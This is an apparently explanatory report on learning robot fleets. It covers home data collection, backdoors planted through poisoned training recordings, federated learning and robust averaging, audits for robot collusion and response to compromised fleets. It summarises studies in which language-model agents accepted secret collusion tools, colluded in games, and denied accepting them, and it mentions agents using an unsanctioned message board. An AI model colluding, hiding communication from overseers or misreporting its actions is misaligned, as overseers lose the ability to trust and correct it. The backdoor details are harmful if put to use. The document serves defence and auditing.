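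The company's published answers promise that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes, SMARTmania reports. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that the company can't make the product better without customers' data. These statements are compatible if most early buyers agree to share data, but a buyer who plans to refuse should find out which skills depend on sharing.

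The promises about camera images are also missing from the privacy policy that 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) require buyers to accept. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before NEO's launch, covers contact details, payments and website visits, but not what the robot's cameras and microphones record. Buyers should ask for separate terms in writing before delivery, and ask whether opting out also stops the company from using earlier recordings.

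Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 21 January, covers photos, videos and recordings of people and their surroundings. The company may use this material to improve its services, including through research and product development. The policy doesn't specify whether the material comes from a robot, an app or both. Customers in some US states can ask Figure to delete their data, but the policy offers no separate way to refuse training. Robots in Life's *Figure 03 by Figure AI*, an entry in a third-party directory, calls the opt-out details unclear and says Figure plans to blur or replace personal information in home recordings before training on them.

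Other makers' robots send less data, or send it only with permission. Amazon says that its household robot Astro sends mapping information to the cloud, but the map data contain no images or video. Astro can't navigate without a map, so an owner can't simply refuse this. Some businesses use Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot for patrols. According to the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, Spot sends service logs regularly and automatically only if the customer has authorised this in advance. A hospital can reasonably ask for the same condition in a contract for carts.

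### The gain that Figure measured

Pooled data can help robots work in unfamiliar homes. In Figure's test in 30 such homes, robots completed 56% of trials with a model first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour, and 9% with a model that had not been trained on it. Market Business News reports that Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same, and counted a trial as completed only if the robot finished the whole task.

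This comparison used data from people, so it doesn't measure how much household robots gain from each other's recordings. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that paid contributors have uploaded over 16 million videos and received $15 million.

1X also trains on video from other sources. It trained the world model it announced in January (1X, 2026) on internet video, then fine-tuned it on robot data. If most of the gain comes from internet video, makers may need fewer pictures from customers' homes than they now ask for. Robot recordings still include the robot's own motor commands and mistakes, which ordinary videos lack.

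Paying contributors makes consent easier to establish, but it doesn't settle whether everyone recorded has consented. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units, to speed up the collection of training data. A landlord's agreement to record in a flat doesn't cover the tenant, and the tenant's agreement doesn't cover visitors.

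### Accidental and planted bad data

Most bad data is probably accidental. A labeller may mark a glass table as free floor, or a company may keep only successful recordings, so the robot never learns how to recover after dropping something. Large collections are hard to check by eye. The robot maker Figure reports that 30 minutes of video arrive every second, or about 43,200 hours a day. Watching all of it at normal speed would take 5,400 people working eight hours a day.

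An attacker may also plant recordings to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an object or a phrase. *AttackVLA* (2025) combined a visual and a written trigger. When both were present, the model carried out a long sequence of movements that the attacker had chosen. Without the trigger, it performed normally, so an ordinary test of its chores would not have revealed the backdoor.

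*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) similarly reports that replacing only five of 500 simulated demonstrations, or 1%, let an attacker hijack the robot's whole movement. *State Backdoor* (2026) used 10% planted data in real recordings of tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. This attack aimed to make the robot fail its task, and its trigger was in the robot's own state, so searching the camera images for a suspicious object would not find it. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) compared four other methods on the same small model, using between 2% and 20% planted data.

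The difficulty of planting bad recordings in 1% of the training data depends on the stage of training. In a set of 16 million videos, an attacker would have to plant 160,000, which would be hard to do unnoticed. But companies often finish training a model with a much smaller set of recordings for particular tasks. If that set has 500 recordings, one household could supply the five bad ones in an evening.

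Limiting how many recordings each household can contribute would help. With at most two recordings per home, an attacker would need at least three homes or accounts to plant five false ones. The company should also record which robot and account each recording came from and which versions of the model used it. Robots need the same provenance for each other's claims. If a recording later turns out to be false, the company can find the others from that source and retrain the model without any of them.

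A maker can also inherit a backdoor by building on someone else's model. In their survey, Liu and colleagues classify backdoors introduced during training as a supply-chain attack, even if the trigger appears only later, in the home. Checks on a maker's own recordings can't find a backdoor already in the downloaded model. Limits outside the model, such as a maximum arm speed or a lock on the stove, work whatever the model has learned.

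### The same flaw in every home

Robots that receive the same model also receive its flaws. Suppose 10,000 humanoids, as many as 1X's factory can initially build in a year, each do ten chores a day, and an update makes them drop a glass once in every 10,000 chores (both rates are invented). The fleet would break about ten glasses on the first day, but an individual owner would wait an average of 1,000 days to see one dropped. Each owner will probably think it was bad luck, and only someone who can compare reports from many homes can see the pattern.

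Central learning lets the maker notice a rare fault early and correct it everywhere with one update. If the robots learned separately, fewer would share any one fault, but their owners would have to discover and correct each fault on their own.

A trigger makes it more dangerous for many robots to run the same model, because it can cause them to fail at the same moment instead of at random. For example, if the trigger were a spoken phrase, a television broadcast could set off robots in thousands of homes. Releasing the model in stages would reveal the flaw only if the trigger occurred in one of the trial homes.

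Correcting a learned flaw can also take longer than fixing a bug in ordinary software. A programmer can change a faulty rule directly, but what a model has learned is spread over millions of parameters. The maker may have to retrain the model and then check that the new version hasn't lost other skills. Until then, robots should go back to an earlier model or stop doing the affected chore.

### What pictures and floor plans give away

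Pictures from iRobot's test vacuums leaked in 2020 at the labelling step. Encrypting the pictures on their way to the company would not have prevented this, because the gig workers who labelled them had to see them. It would have been safer to show workers only the part of each picture they needed, with people already removed, and to keep the files on a system that didn't allow downloads.

Removing names doesn't make a recording anonymous, because the view from a window can show the street. Even a floor plan without pictures can identify a home. Suppose a flat has four rooms and a vacuum can distinguish 20 sizes for each. This gives 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, more than the number of flats in many towns. Real flats are less varied, and a plan may match every flat on one side of a building. But if the plan also shows a cot in the second bedroom, someone who knows which of those flats has one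 might be able to identify the home.

Recordings also remain a risk for as long as the company keeps them. Kathleen McGee, a lawyer quoted by TechRadar, warns that others could obtain them through a subpoena, a search warrant or an intrusion. A server flaw like the DJI Romo's could also expose them. McGee adds that training a model on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner who wants to refuse should therefore do so before the robot first records, because deleting a file later may not remove its influence on the model.

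But if most people refuse, the model learns mainly from the homes of those who don't mind, and the robot may do worse in everyone else's. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about NEO learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it a breach of privacy and only 48 were happy with it, while most of the others were undecided. The respondents were volunteers answering a light-hearted poll, so the results are weak evidence of what buyers think.

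### Sending updates instead of recordings

Federated learning tries to keep the benefit of pooled data without pooling the recordings. *FedVLA* (2025) gives the reason for trying this with robots, which is that the examples they need often come from people's homes and expose private information. The server sends every robot a copy of the model. Each robot trains its copy on its own recordings and sends back only the change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and sends out the new version:

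*θ*ₙₑ𝓌 = *θ* + Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the update from robot *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total across all robots. A robot with twice as many examples has twice as much influence, so the server should cap any *n*ₖ it can't check.

Updates can be large. The model in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* is small by current standards, but it has 450 million parameters. At two bytes each, one complete update is about 900 MB, and training takes many rounds. Robots can send less data by sharing only some of the parameters.

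Whether robots share recordings or only learned updates affects how well they learn. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three pretrained models on 40 simulated tasks and six tasks with real robots, with the data split between two or three sites. Which parameters the sites shared mattered more than which of three averaging methods they used. On real robots, it was difficult to match ordinary training on pooled recordings because the sites differed more than in simulation. Homes probably differ even more than research sites, so an owner who keeps recordings at home may have to accept a somewhat less capable robot.

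One way to deal with these differences is to limit how far each robot's copy of the model drifts during local training. *Federated Subspace Guided Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation for Non-IID Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) does this by comparing the copy with a fixed version from the server. The method is meant to help robots with different data learn together, not to keep out attackers.

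### What an update can still reveal

An update comes from the recordings, so it can contain traces of them. Consider a very simple model that multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ of a picture by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results to predict a number *y*. If the robot trains on one picture, the change in the weights is

Δ*w*ᵢ = −*η* (*w*·*x* − *y*) *x*ᵢ

where *η* is a fixed step size and *w*·*x* is the prediction. Everything in front of *x*ᵢ is the same for all pixels. The update is therefore the picture itself, only brighter, darker or inverted, and anyone who reads it can see the room.

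Real models are far more complicated, but in 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that they could also reconstruct training pictures from the updates of deep networks when each update came from only a few pictures. An update based on thousands of pictures mixes them together, so a robot should train on many recordings before it sends an update. Even then, the update may reveal a general fact about the home. If it mainly improves the model's handling of wheelchairs, for example, somebody there probably uses one.

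With secure aggregation, robots can hide their individual updates from the server. Suppose one robot's update is 3, another's is 5, and they have secretly agreed on the random number 100. The first robot adds 100 to its update and sends 103, while the second subtracts 100 and sends −95. The server adds these to get 8, the correct total, without learning either update. In a larger fleet, each robot agrees on such numbers with several others.

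Differential privacy, a further protection, limits the size of each update and adds random noise, so the result depends very little on any one home. More noise gives more privacy but makes the model less accurate. Buyers should ask which of these protections a maker uses, because a maker that keeps recordings in the home may still use none of them.

### Averaging when one update is bad

If recordings stay in the home, the company also can't inspect them. Someone who controls a robot can train it on planted data or make up an update. For example, if a model has a single parameter, and nineteen robots send an update of 1 while one sends −40, the mean is (19 − 40)/20 = −1.05, so one robot has reversed the direction of the whole fleet's update.

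The server can use an average that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1. A trimmed mean, which here discards the highest and lowest values, also gives 1. The server can instead limit every update to the range from −2 to 2, which turns −40 into −2 and gives a mean of 0.85. These methods resemble the rule hospital carts use to discard extreme measurements, but here the result changes the robots' future behaviour rather than one estimate.

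They also discard updates from honest but unusual homes. Suppose the parameter controls how fast the robot moves near people, and three of the twenty homes have a resident who is unsteady on their feet. The robots in those three homes have learned to slow down, so they send −3, while the other seventeen send 1. The table compares this case with the malicious update.

| Method | One bad update of −40 | Three honest updates of −3 |
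|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.05 | 0.40 |
| Mean after limiting updates to ±2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest value | 1 | 0.56 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

The median, which protects best against the attack, gives the three homes no influence. The people in those homes may need a careful robot more than anyone else, and the next update could make their robots faster. The server can't determine from the number alone whether an unusual update is an attack or reflects what a robot learned in its home.

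Outlier-resistant averaging also has limits. If eleven of the twenty robots are bad, they control the median. A careful attacker can spread a backdoor over many parameters and rounds so that each update looks normal. Secure aggregation makes the problem worse, because a server that sees only the total can't sort the individual values. Cryptographic methods can check that a hidden update stays within a limit, but they require more computation.

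A maker can avoid some of this conflict by letting the model differ between homes. The robots could share the parameters for recognising and grasping objects, while each robot keeps a small set for speed and distance that it adjusts at home and the server never overwrites. Before each release, the maker should test the new model in homes with wheelchairs, hospital beds, small children and dark carpets, with the residents' consent, and publish those results separately, because an average over all the test homes would hide a robot that had become too fast for a few of them.

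## Testing whether robots collude

Robots that run the same learned model can make the same false report without agreeing on anything, so matching false entries in a log don't prove that they colluded against their owner. To investigate further, the owner has to change the conditions the robots work under and check whether the false entries stop. The main experiments on collusion used software agents without bodies, so they show what language models may do when they plan for a team, but not how often commercial robots collude.

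### Four explanations for one patrol log

In a hypothetical example, two robots patrol a hotel at night. A robot's round counts as done only when the other robot confirms it, and the manufacturer's software gives a robot one credit for every confirmed round. In the morning, the log lists the third floor as checked and confirmed. This entry has four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | Whose aim it served |
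|---|---|---|
| Useful coordination | One robot's battery was low, so the other took over its round and checked the floor | The hotel's |
| Obeying an intruder | Someone with a stolen password told both robots to stay away and log the floor as checked | The intruder's |
| Shared error | A bad update labelled the second floor as the third on both maps, so one robot checked the wrong floor and the other confirmed it | Nobody's |
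| Collusion | Both planners have learned that confirming each other's rounds earns credits, and neither robot went there | The robots' own |

It is enough that training or a scoring rule has favoured behaviour that raises the robots' credits at the hotel's expense, even if the robots don't want credits in any human sense.

Rules that discard extreme values tolerate a fixed number of bad robots whether or not the robots act together, but the hotel can't repair the fault until it knows the cause.

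### Forms that collusion could take

Robots that act as witnesses for each other can collude by confirming rounds that the other skipped. This works only while the same two robots keep witnessing each other. If a fleet of ten robots assigns witnesses at random, a robot gets its accomplice only one time in nine.

Robots that belong to different owners could coordinate their bids for work. Suppose a hotel gives each delivery to the robot that bids lowest and pays it the second-lowest bid. Three robots can do a delivery at a cost of €4, €6 and €9. If each bids its cost, the €4 robot wins and receives €6. No robot gains by changing only its own bid. The €4 robot receives €6 for any bid below €6, and the €6 robot could win only by bidding less than €4, which would earn it €4 for a job that costs it €6.

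An agreement between the two cheaper robots does help them. If the €6 robot asks for €10 instead, the hotel pays €9 for the same delivery, and the pair has an extra €3 to share. *SPARCAS* (2019) uses a second-price auction to stop robots from exaggerating how urgently they need to go first where their paths cross. This removes the incentive for one robot to lie alone, but such a rule can still let two robots gain by agreeing on a false bid. If the robots' owners ordered the false bids, the owners are fixing prices and using the robots as tools. The robots themselves are colluding if their planning software arrives at the arrangement without such an order.

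Robots could also withhold reports from people. Suppose a hospital takes carts out of service for inspection when they report damage, and two carts scrape each other in a corridor without a camera. If both leave the collision out of their logs, the logs contain no false entry to check. The hospital can make the omission easier to notice by having each cart's bumper write to a separate record that the planner can't edit.

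### No documented case, and one staged video

None of the studies, security audits or news reports cited so far documents home or service robots colluding. Some robots could still have colluded, since an owner who reads only the robots' own logs would be unlikely to notice it.

A video that had spread widely in China by late November 2024 appears to show robots colluding. Feng's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* describes the surveillance footage, recorded around midnight in August. Erbai, a small white robot from the start-up Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, approaches several larger robots in a dark exhibition hall and asks whether they are working overtime. One answers that they never get off work and that it has no home. Erbai then tells the robots to go home, and they follow it.

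Erbai's manufacturer said that the scene was a test and that Erbai had received a command to persuade the other robots, but that nobody had expected them to really follow, according to Deccan Herald. The video's creator said she gave the order herself and had agreed the experiment with the Shanghai company that ran the showroom, according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site. She said Erbai received the larger robots' operating protocol and the necessary permissions. The twelve robots never left the building, because the door wasn't connected to the network.

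Reports differ on how Erbai got access. The Kashmir Monitor, which relies on the British tabloid The Sun, reports that a spokesperson for the manufacturer attributed it to a security loophole rather than permission. The video shows an intrusion if the spokesperson is right, or robots obeying an authorised command if the creator is. Neither would be collusion, because the robots were carrying out a person's order. All of these outlets repeat statements by the people involved, so the technical details remain uncertain.

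### How to measure a coalition's gain

The evidence from software agents is better. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited teams of language-model agents in three simulated jobs: sharing out software tasks, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings. In the first job, which is much like dividing rooms among robots, each agent can claim one task and has private information about how well its skills fit. The team loses points if two agents claim the same task. The agents exchange messages for several rounds before choosing.

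Every job has a score *F* that the whole team is supposed to maximise. A coalition is a group of two or more agents that can coordinate. It counts as collusive if its choices cost the team at least a chosen amount Δ:

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*ₛ, *x*₋ₛ) ≥ Δ

Here *x*\* stands for what the team does in normal operation, *x*ₛ for the coalition's choices and *x*₋ₛ for everyone else's, which stay fixed. The formula measures the team's loss but doesn't identify its cause. Two cleaning robots with worn brushes could cause the same loss without colluding, so the result needs to be compared with runs in which the agents had no opportunity to collude.

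Nakamura and colleagues also measure who benefited. An agent's regret is the difference between the best score it could have got, given what the others did, and the score it got:

δᵢ = max *r*ᵢ(any choice by *i*, others unchanged) − *r*ᵢ(actual choices)

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. Suppose four robots choose floors to clean, and two of them form a coalition. Each coalition member scores one point less than its best available choice would have earned, while each of the other two scores four points less. The coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. A positive value means that coalition members had less regret, on average, than their teammates.

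### Talking about collusion and doing it

To test whether agents collude without being told to, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They kept the task and instructions the same and did not hint that the pair should use the channel against anyone. In a second set of runs, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of 19 models changed compared with runs in which all agents used one public channel.

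| Change from the public channel | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Rating for collusive talk rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If the private channel had no effect, chance alone would still raise the coalition advantage in about half of the 19 models, or nine or ten, so the 11 in the first row are weak evidence of an effect. Averaged over all 19, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect an effect on what the agents did. It did detect an effect on what they wrote, with the rating for collusive talk rising by 0.51 points on average (interval from 0.35 to 0.71).

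GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. When Nakamura and colleagues raised the number of test set-ups for this model from 10 to 50, a private channel increased its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They treat the finding as exploratory because they had picked the model for its high earlier result. They also found that smaller models favoured the pair more in their actions than larger ones did, which matters for robots that run a small model on board.

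In the study, "collusion on paper" means that agents plan to collude in their messages but then often choose ordinary actions. Pairs running Kimi K2 did this even when instructed to favour each other. Letting them choose before everyone else barely helped them, although better options were available. In the hotel, two robots might write "let's skip the third floor" and then both patrol it. The hotel would lose nothing that night, but it should still investigate the planners.

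Collusion is harder to notice when robots don't discuss it. Two robots could exchange only harmless messages such as "I'll take floor two" and still leave floor three unchecked. A person or program that reads only their messages would miss this, so an audit has to measure their actions as well.

Collusion can also go undetected in the team's total score. In the simulated hospitals, coalitions that included the agent distributing supplies usually gained an advantage when instructed to benefit themselves, while the team's overall result stayed about as good as an honest team's. Coalitions made up only of hospital departments had less control over shared resources and were less successful. In a robot fleet, the equivalents of the supply agent would be the programs that assign chargers and lifts, and an auditor with limited time should start with them.

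### Whether agents accept a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in a four-player game tools for colluding and recorded whether the agents accepted. One tool was a private channel to a partner, and the other was a secret strategy hint for both partners. The researchers told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became available only if the partner also agreed.

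Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer, but their acceptance rates for the private channel changed when the wording changed.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | With ethical concerns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |
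| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

More recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. A maker that adds a direct link between two robots will probably describe it neutrally, for example as a way to save time, so a test that labels the link as unfair would give a falsely reassuring result. A warning in the prompt looks like an easy safeguard for larger models, but it was less reliable for the smallest ones. Three of the four models with seven or eight billion parameters still accepted more than half of the offers.

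A refusal doesn't always show that a model recognised the unfairness. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered useful tools that every player could have, Qwen2.5-72B accepted all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them, as it had refused the unfair tools, so it may have been generally reluctant to accept tools offered in this way.

An alliance also fails if either side refuses. GPT-4.1 accepted every private channel described as unfair, but only 30% of its alliances took effect, mainly because it often chose Claude as its partner and Claude declined. Mixing models within a fleet could therefore help prevent collusion, as long as at least one of them refuses.

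### What agents did with the secret tools

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models use the tools while playing Liar's Bar, a card game in which players put cards face down and announce what they are. Only the next player may challenge, and the loser of a challenge moves closer to elimination. The next player is like the only possible witness to a robot's patrol round.

When partners had a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, while their bluffing rate rose only from 43.9% to 51.4%. Their average score per game roughly tripled, from 10.3 to 31.8 points. Of the 1,869 private messages, 73.7% contained an agreement not to challenge each other and 79.6% revealed the sender's cards. These agents actually colluded, whereas many of the agents with private channels in the cooperative jobs only talked about it.

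Cleanup, the other game, is closer to household work. Players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps. Once two players had a secret tool, the others almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their scores levelled off. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly the rewards were spread among the players, with 1 meaning equal shares. The value was 0.94 without secret tools, 0.67 with the private channel and 0.79 with the hints.

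The results with hints are weaker evidence of collusion because the partners were partly following instructions. In Liar's Bar, the hint told them not to challenge each other. The private channel only let them exchange messages, and they came up with the agreements themselves.

An audit also has to allow for communication channels that nobody provided. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe one in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Agents may also hide messages to each other in text that looks ordinary to a person.

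### An audit for a robot fleet

An owner can adapt the method from the software experiments. Nobody has tested the following procedure on a robot fleet, and the numbers are invented.

1. **Define the owner's objective.** A hotel with four cleaning robots, A to D, counts the rooms that are clean by three in the afternoon. "Keep the hotel tidy" would be too vague to measure.
2. **Compute the best joint result.** Honest work yields 30 rooms a day.
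3. **Run the team with and without private messages.** Everything else stays the same, including the rooms, the robots and the instructions.
4. **Compare the logs with independent sensors.** Door contacts, lift records or a member of staff can show which rooms a robot really entered.

Suppose the maker's software gives a robot one credit if it finishes early with all its rooms confirmed. Robots A and B each skip three rooms and confirm each other's work.

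| | Credits for A | Credits for B | Clean rooms for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A and B vouch for each other | 1 | 1 | 24 |

The owner's loss is 30 − 24 = 6 rooms, so the pair is collusive for any Δ up to 6. Nakamura and colleagues describe a coalition as if it maximised a mixture of the team's score and its own:

(1 − λ) × *F* + λ × *C*

Here *C* is the coalition's own gain, and λ is the weight it gives to that gain, from 0 for an honest team to 1 for a pair that ignores the owner. Honest work is worth 30(1 − λ) to the pair, and vouching is worth 24(1 − λ) + 2λ, so vouching is worth more only if λ is above 0.75. If a credit counted as much as six rooms, a λ above one third would be enough. The robots don't calculate λ, but the formula shows how the maker can make collusion less attractive, by keeping credits small and awarding them only for rooms that an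 independent sensor has confirmed.

Coalition advantage would not reveal that A and B are colluding. Measured in rooms, A and B each clean three fewer than they could have, while C and D clean as many as they could. The coalition advantage is therefore −3, which makes it look as if A and B lost out. Measured in credits, it is zero, because no robot could have earned another credit by changing only its own behaviour. The measure suits agents that compete for the best tasks, not agents that avoid work together. Total loss can also miss collusion, because the hospital coalitions could gain an advantage without lowering the team's total, so a fleet owner should calculate both.

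### Comparing runs and checking rooms

Switching off private messages removes both the pair's secrecy and a way for it to exchange information, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't fully separate these effects. An owner can add a third set of runs in which the pair keeps its link but every message also goes to the other robots and the staff.

| Link between A and B | Clean rooms in the robots' log | Clean rooms according to sensors |
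|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Open to everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Private | 30 | 24 |

In these invented results, the log is the same in every row, and only the sensors show that rooms are missing. No rooms are missing when others can read the messages, so secrecy is the likely cause. If the sensors had also shown 24 rooms with an open link, the robots might just have been distracting each other.

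Real results would vary from day to day, so comparing totals would make robots that skip a few rooms much harder to catch than robots that skip many. If an honest team's daily total has a standard deviation of two rooms, a loss of six rooms a day would show up within a few days. With a loss of one room a day, it would take about 32 days with the private link and 32 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

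Checking individual rooms is often faster. If A and B have skipped six of the 30 rooms and a staff member inspects five rooms at random, the chance of finding at least one skipped room is about 70%. Over two such days, it rises to 91%. The robots must not know in advance which rooms the inspector will choose.

In one software experiment, agents spread a false claim that another agent was unavailable. When Nakamura and colleagues showed all agents a record of that agent's real availability, the number that believed the claim fell from 8 of 40 to none. The record has to come from outside the coalition. Questioning the robots is no substitute, because Zeng and Rudzicz found that some recent models denied having accepted a secret tool when only their public report was visible.

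Finding a skipped room doesn't yet establish collusion. The hotel can then change one condition at a time for a few days.

| Change | If the false entries stop, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Switch off the private link between the two robots | Collusion through that link |
| Cut remote access and replace all passwords | An intruder |
| Restore the earlier map and software | A shared error |

These tests can mislead, because an intruder may have left a program on the robots that runs without remote access, and two planners that have often worked together may keep up an arrangement without further messages. Robots that coordinate by watching each other, as Figure's bed-making humanoids did, have no link to switch off, so the hotel would have to put them on different floors.

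The auditor also has to know which robots to examine. Nakamura and colleagues knew because they had chosen the coalition's members themselves. A hospital with 40 carts has 780 possible pairs, and testing each pair for a day would take more than two years. It is more practical to assign witnesses at random and look for pairs whose confirmations fail inspection unusually often.

### Rigged incentives

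A sceptic can object that the researchers set up the experiments to produce collusion. Liar's Bar rewards deception, and Zeng and Rudzicz told the agents to maximise their survival and points. In the cooperative jobs, the clearest collusion came from agents told to favour their own pair. A cleaning robot normally has no rival to eliminate and no secret ally.

Further tests partly support the objection. Without the instruction to maximise points, acceptance of secret hints fell from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to 24% for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4.1 still accepted every private channel, and the eight models with openly available parameters answered exactly as before. The games with secret tools used only four small models and three random seeds per condition, so they provide little evidence of how stronger models would play.

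Agents given a private channel but not told to collude are the most relevant case for an ordinary household. Their messages became somewhat more suspicious, but the experiment found no reliable change in their actions across the 19 models. This result is a reason to test fleets, but it doesn't justify assuming that they collude. Each job in the experiment consisted of a single decision, and most teams used copies of one model, whereas robots work together for months and may run different software. These differences could make collusion easier or harder.

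Incentives that look artificial in a game can also arise by accident in a real fleet. For example, if a maker rewards robots for closing jobs quickly, the robots can score well without serving the owner's interest. An owner can ask the maker what the robots' training rewarded and who checked that the work was done.

### False alarms on honest teamwork

Agents may also make private arrangements simply to work well together. Nakamura and colleagues' examples of unprompted collusion include a message in which an agent claims a task that suits its skills and proposes that the pair avoid duplicates. Most owners would welcome the same message between a robot vacuum and a robot mop. Its effect on the other agents might make it suspicious, but the message alone doesn't show that effect.

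People disagree about such messages too. Three people rated the same 36 conversations for the study. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 on whether collusion had occurred, but only 0.51 on whether agents had tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. The language model that rated the conversations agreed with people about as well as one person agreed with the others, so its ratings are similarly uncertain.

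A monitor that stops collusion can still be too strict. Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel of pairs instructed to favour themselves, and post any suspicious arrangement where the whole team could read it. Over 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even a harmless one, and the test didn't measure how many honest agreements it would flag.

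In a home, such a monitor would flag the vacuum and the mop every time they agreed on which should clean the hall first. The owner could avoid this by having the robots make such agreements on a shared channel, which requires no special permission. If the monitor then flags a private message, the owner should inspect the floor, and treat the message as evidence of collusion only if some cleaning wasn't done and no problem with the map, software or passwords explains why.

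## Detecting, stopping and reporting a compromised fleet

If an intruder turns out to have caused skipped rooms or false reports, the owner has to regain control of the robots before working out exactly what happened. There seems to be no published account of a home, hotel or hospital recovering from an attack on its robots, so the advice on how to respond draws on ordinary computer security, and the examples are invented. The description of legal duties relies mainly on official texts and law firms' summaries as of December 2026.

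### Six steps and what each one needs

| Step | What people do | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Find commands or faults that several robots share | Logs stored outside the robots, with matching clocks |
| Isolate | Cut suspect robots off from the others and the server | A separate key for each robot |
| Stop | Bring the robots to a safe state | Stop controls, and a fallback for every task |
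| Repair | Remove the flaw and anything the intruder left behind | Clean, signed software that staff can install without trusting the robot |
| Notify | Tell the maker, the authorities and the people affected | A contract that names who reports what |
| Return to service | Restart a few robots, then the rest | A test route and a record of normal behaviour |

If a cart is driving towards someone, the first priority is to stop it. Disconnecting a cart from the network can make it harder to stop, because it may continue with its last command and miss the order to halt. The stop signal therefore needs a channel that stays open when the operator closes the others. Once a suspect robot has stopped safely, staff should leave it switched on until someone has copied its data, since cutting the power can erase traces of the intrusion.

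### Signs that several robots are affected

Logs that keep only the last sender of a message can hide where it started. Suppose five carts avoid the same corridor, and each cart's log lists a different cart as the sender of the warning. If the logs also record which robot first made the claim, all five warnings may trace back to one robot at reception. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, most unsafe acts followed forwarded messages.

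Another sign is a command with no known source, which needs an explanation. Each command should identify the account, timetable or program that issued it. A cart that leaves its bay at three in the morning, for example, may be following a timetable, and the record would show this. An intruder with a stolen password will look like a real user, so the operator should also ask the account's owner whether they gave the order.

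Robots rarely develop the same fault at the same time by chance. If each of twelve robots stops without explanation once every ten days, and the stops are independent, three of them will stop within ten minutes of each other less than once in 80 years. Such a cluster almost certainly has a shared cause, though that could be a power cut or a bad update rather than an attack.

An intruder who controls a robot can edit its log. Each robot should therefore send its log entries immediately to a separate store, where it can add entries but not change them. The robots' clocks should agree to within about a second, or nobody can tell which robot acted first.

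*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will soon make some of these records compulsory in the EU. Machines will have to collect evidence of changes to their software and show at any time which safety-related software they are running. Records of these changes and of new safety software will have to remain available for five years. Machines that learn and act with some autonomy will also have to keep data on their safety software's decisions for one year. The regulation reserves both sets of records for proving to a national authority that the machine complies, so an owner who wants logs for investigating incidents should ask for them in the purchase contract.

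### Cutting off one robot

To cut off a cart, the operator revokes its key by telling the server and every other robot to reject that key. This doesn't require the cart's cooperation. But a robot in a lift without reception will keep accepting the key until it receives the message, so the operator needs confirmation from each robot. If the carts share a Wi-Fi password, the operator also has to change it on all the others.

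Revoking a robot's key blocks its new messages but leaves its old claims in place. If the cart reported an hour ago that the stairs were clear, another robot may still rely on that report. The planner should withdraw everything the cart has reported since it was last known to be uncompromised. It can do this only if it has recorded which robot made each claim and when.

An intruder with access to the fleet manager could also revoke the keys of healthy robots. One safeguard is to let a single operator cut off one or two robots but require a second person's approval for more.

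### Stopping the whole fleet

The simplest fleet-wide stop is a command sent to every robot at once. If each of twelve robots has a 95% chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them stop is only 54% (0.95¹²). Sending it three times raises this to over 99.8% if the failures are independent, but repetition won't help reach a robot in a lift that blocks the signal.

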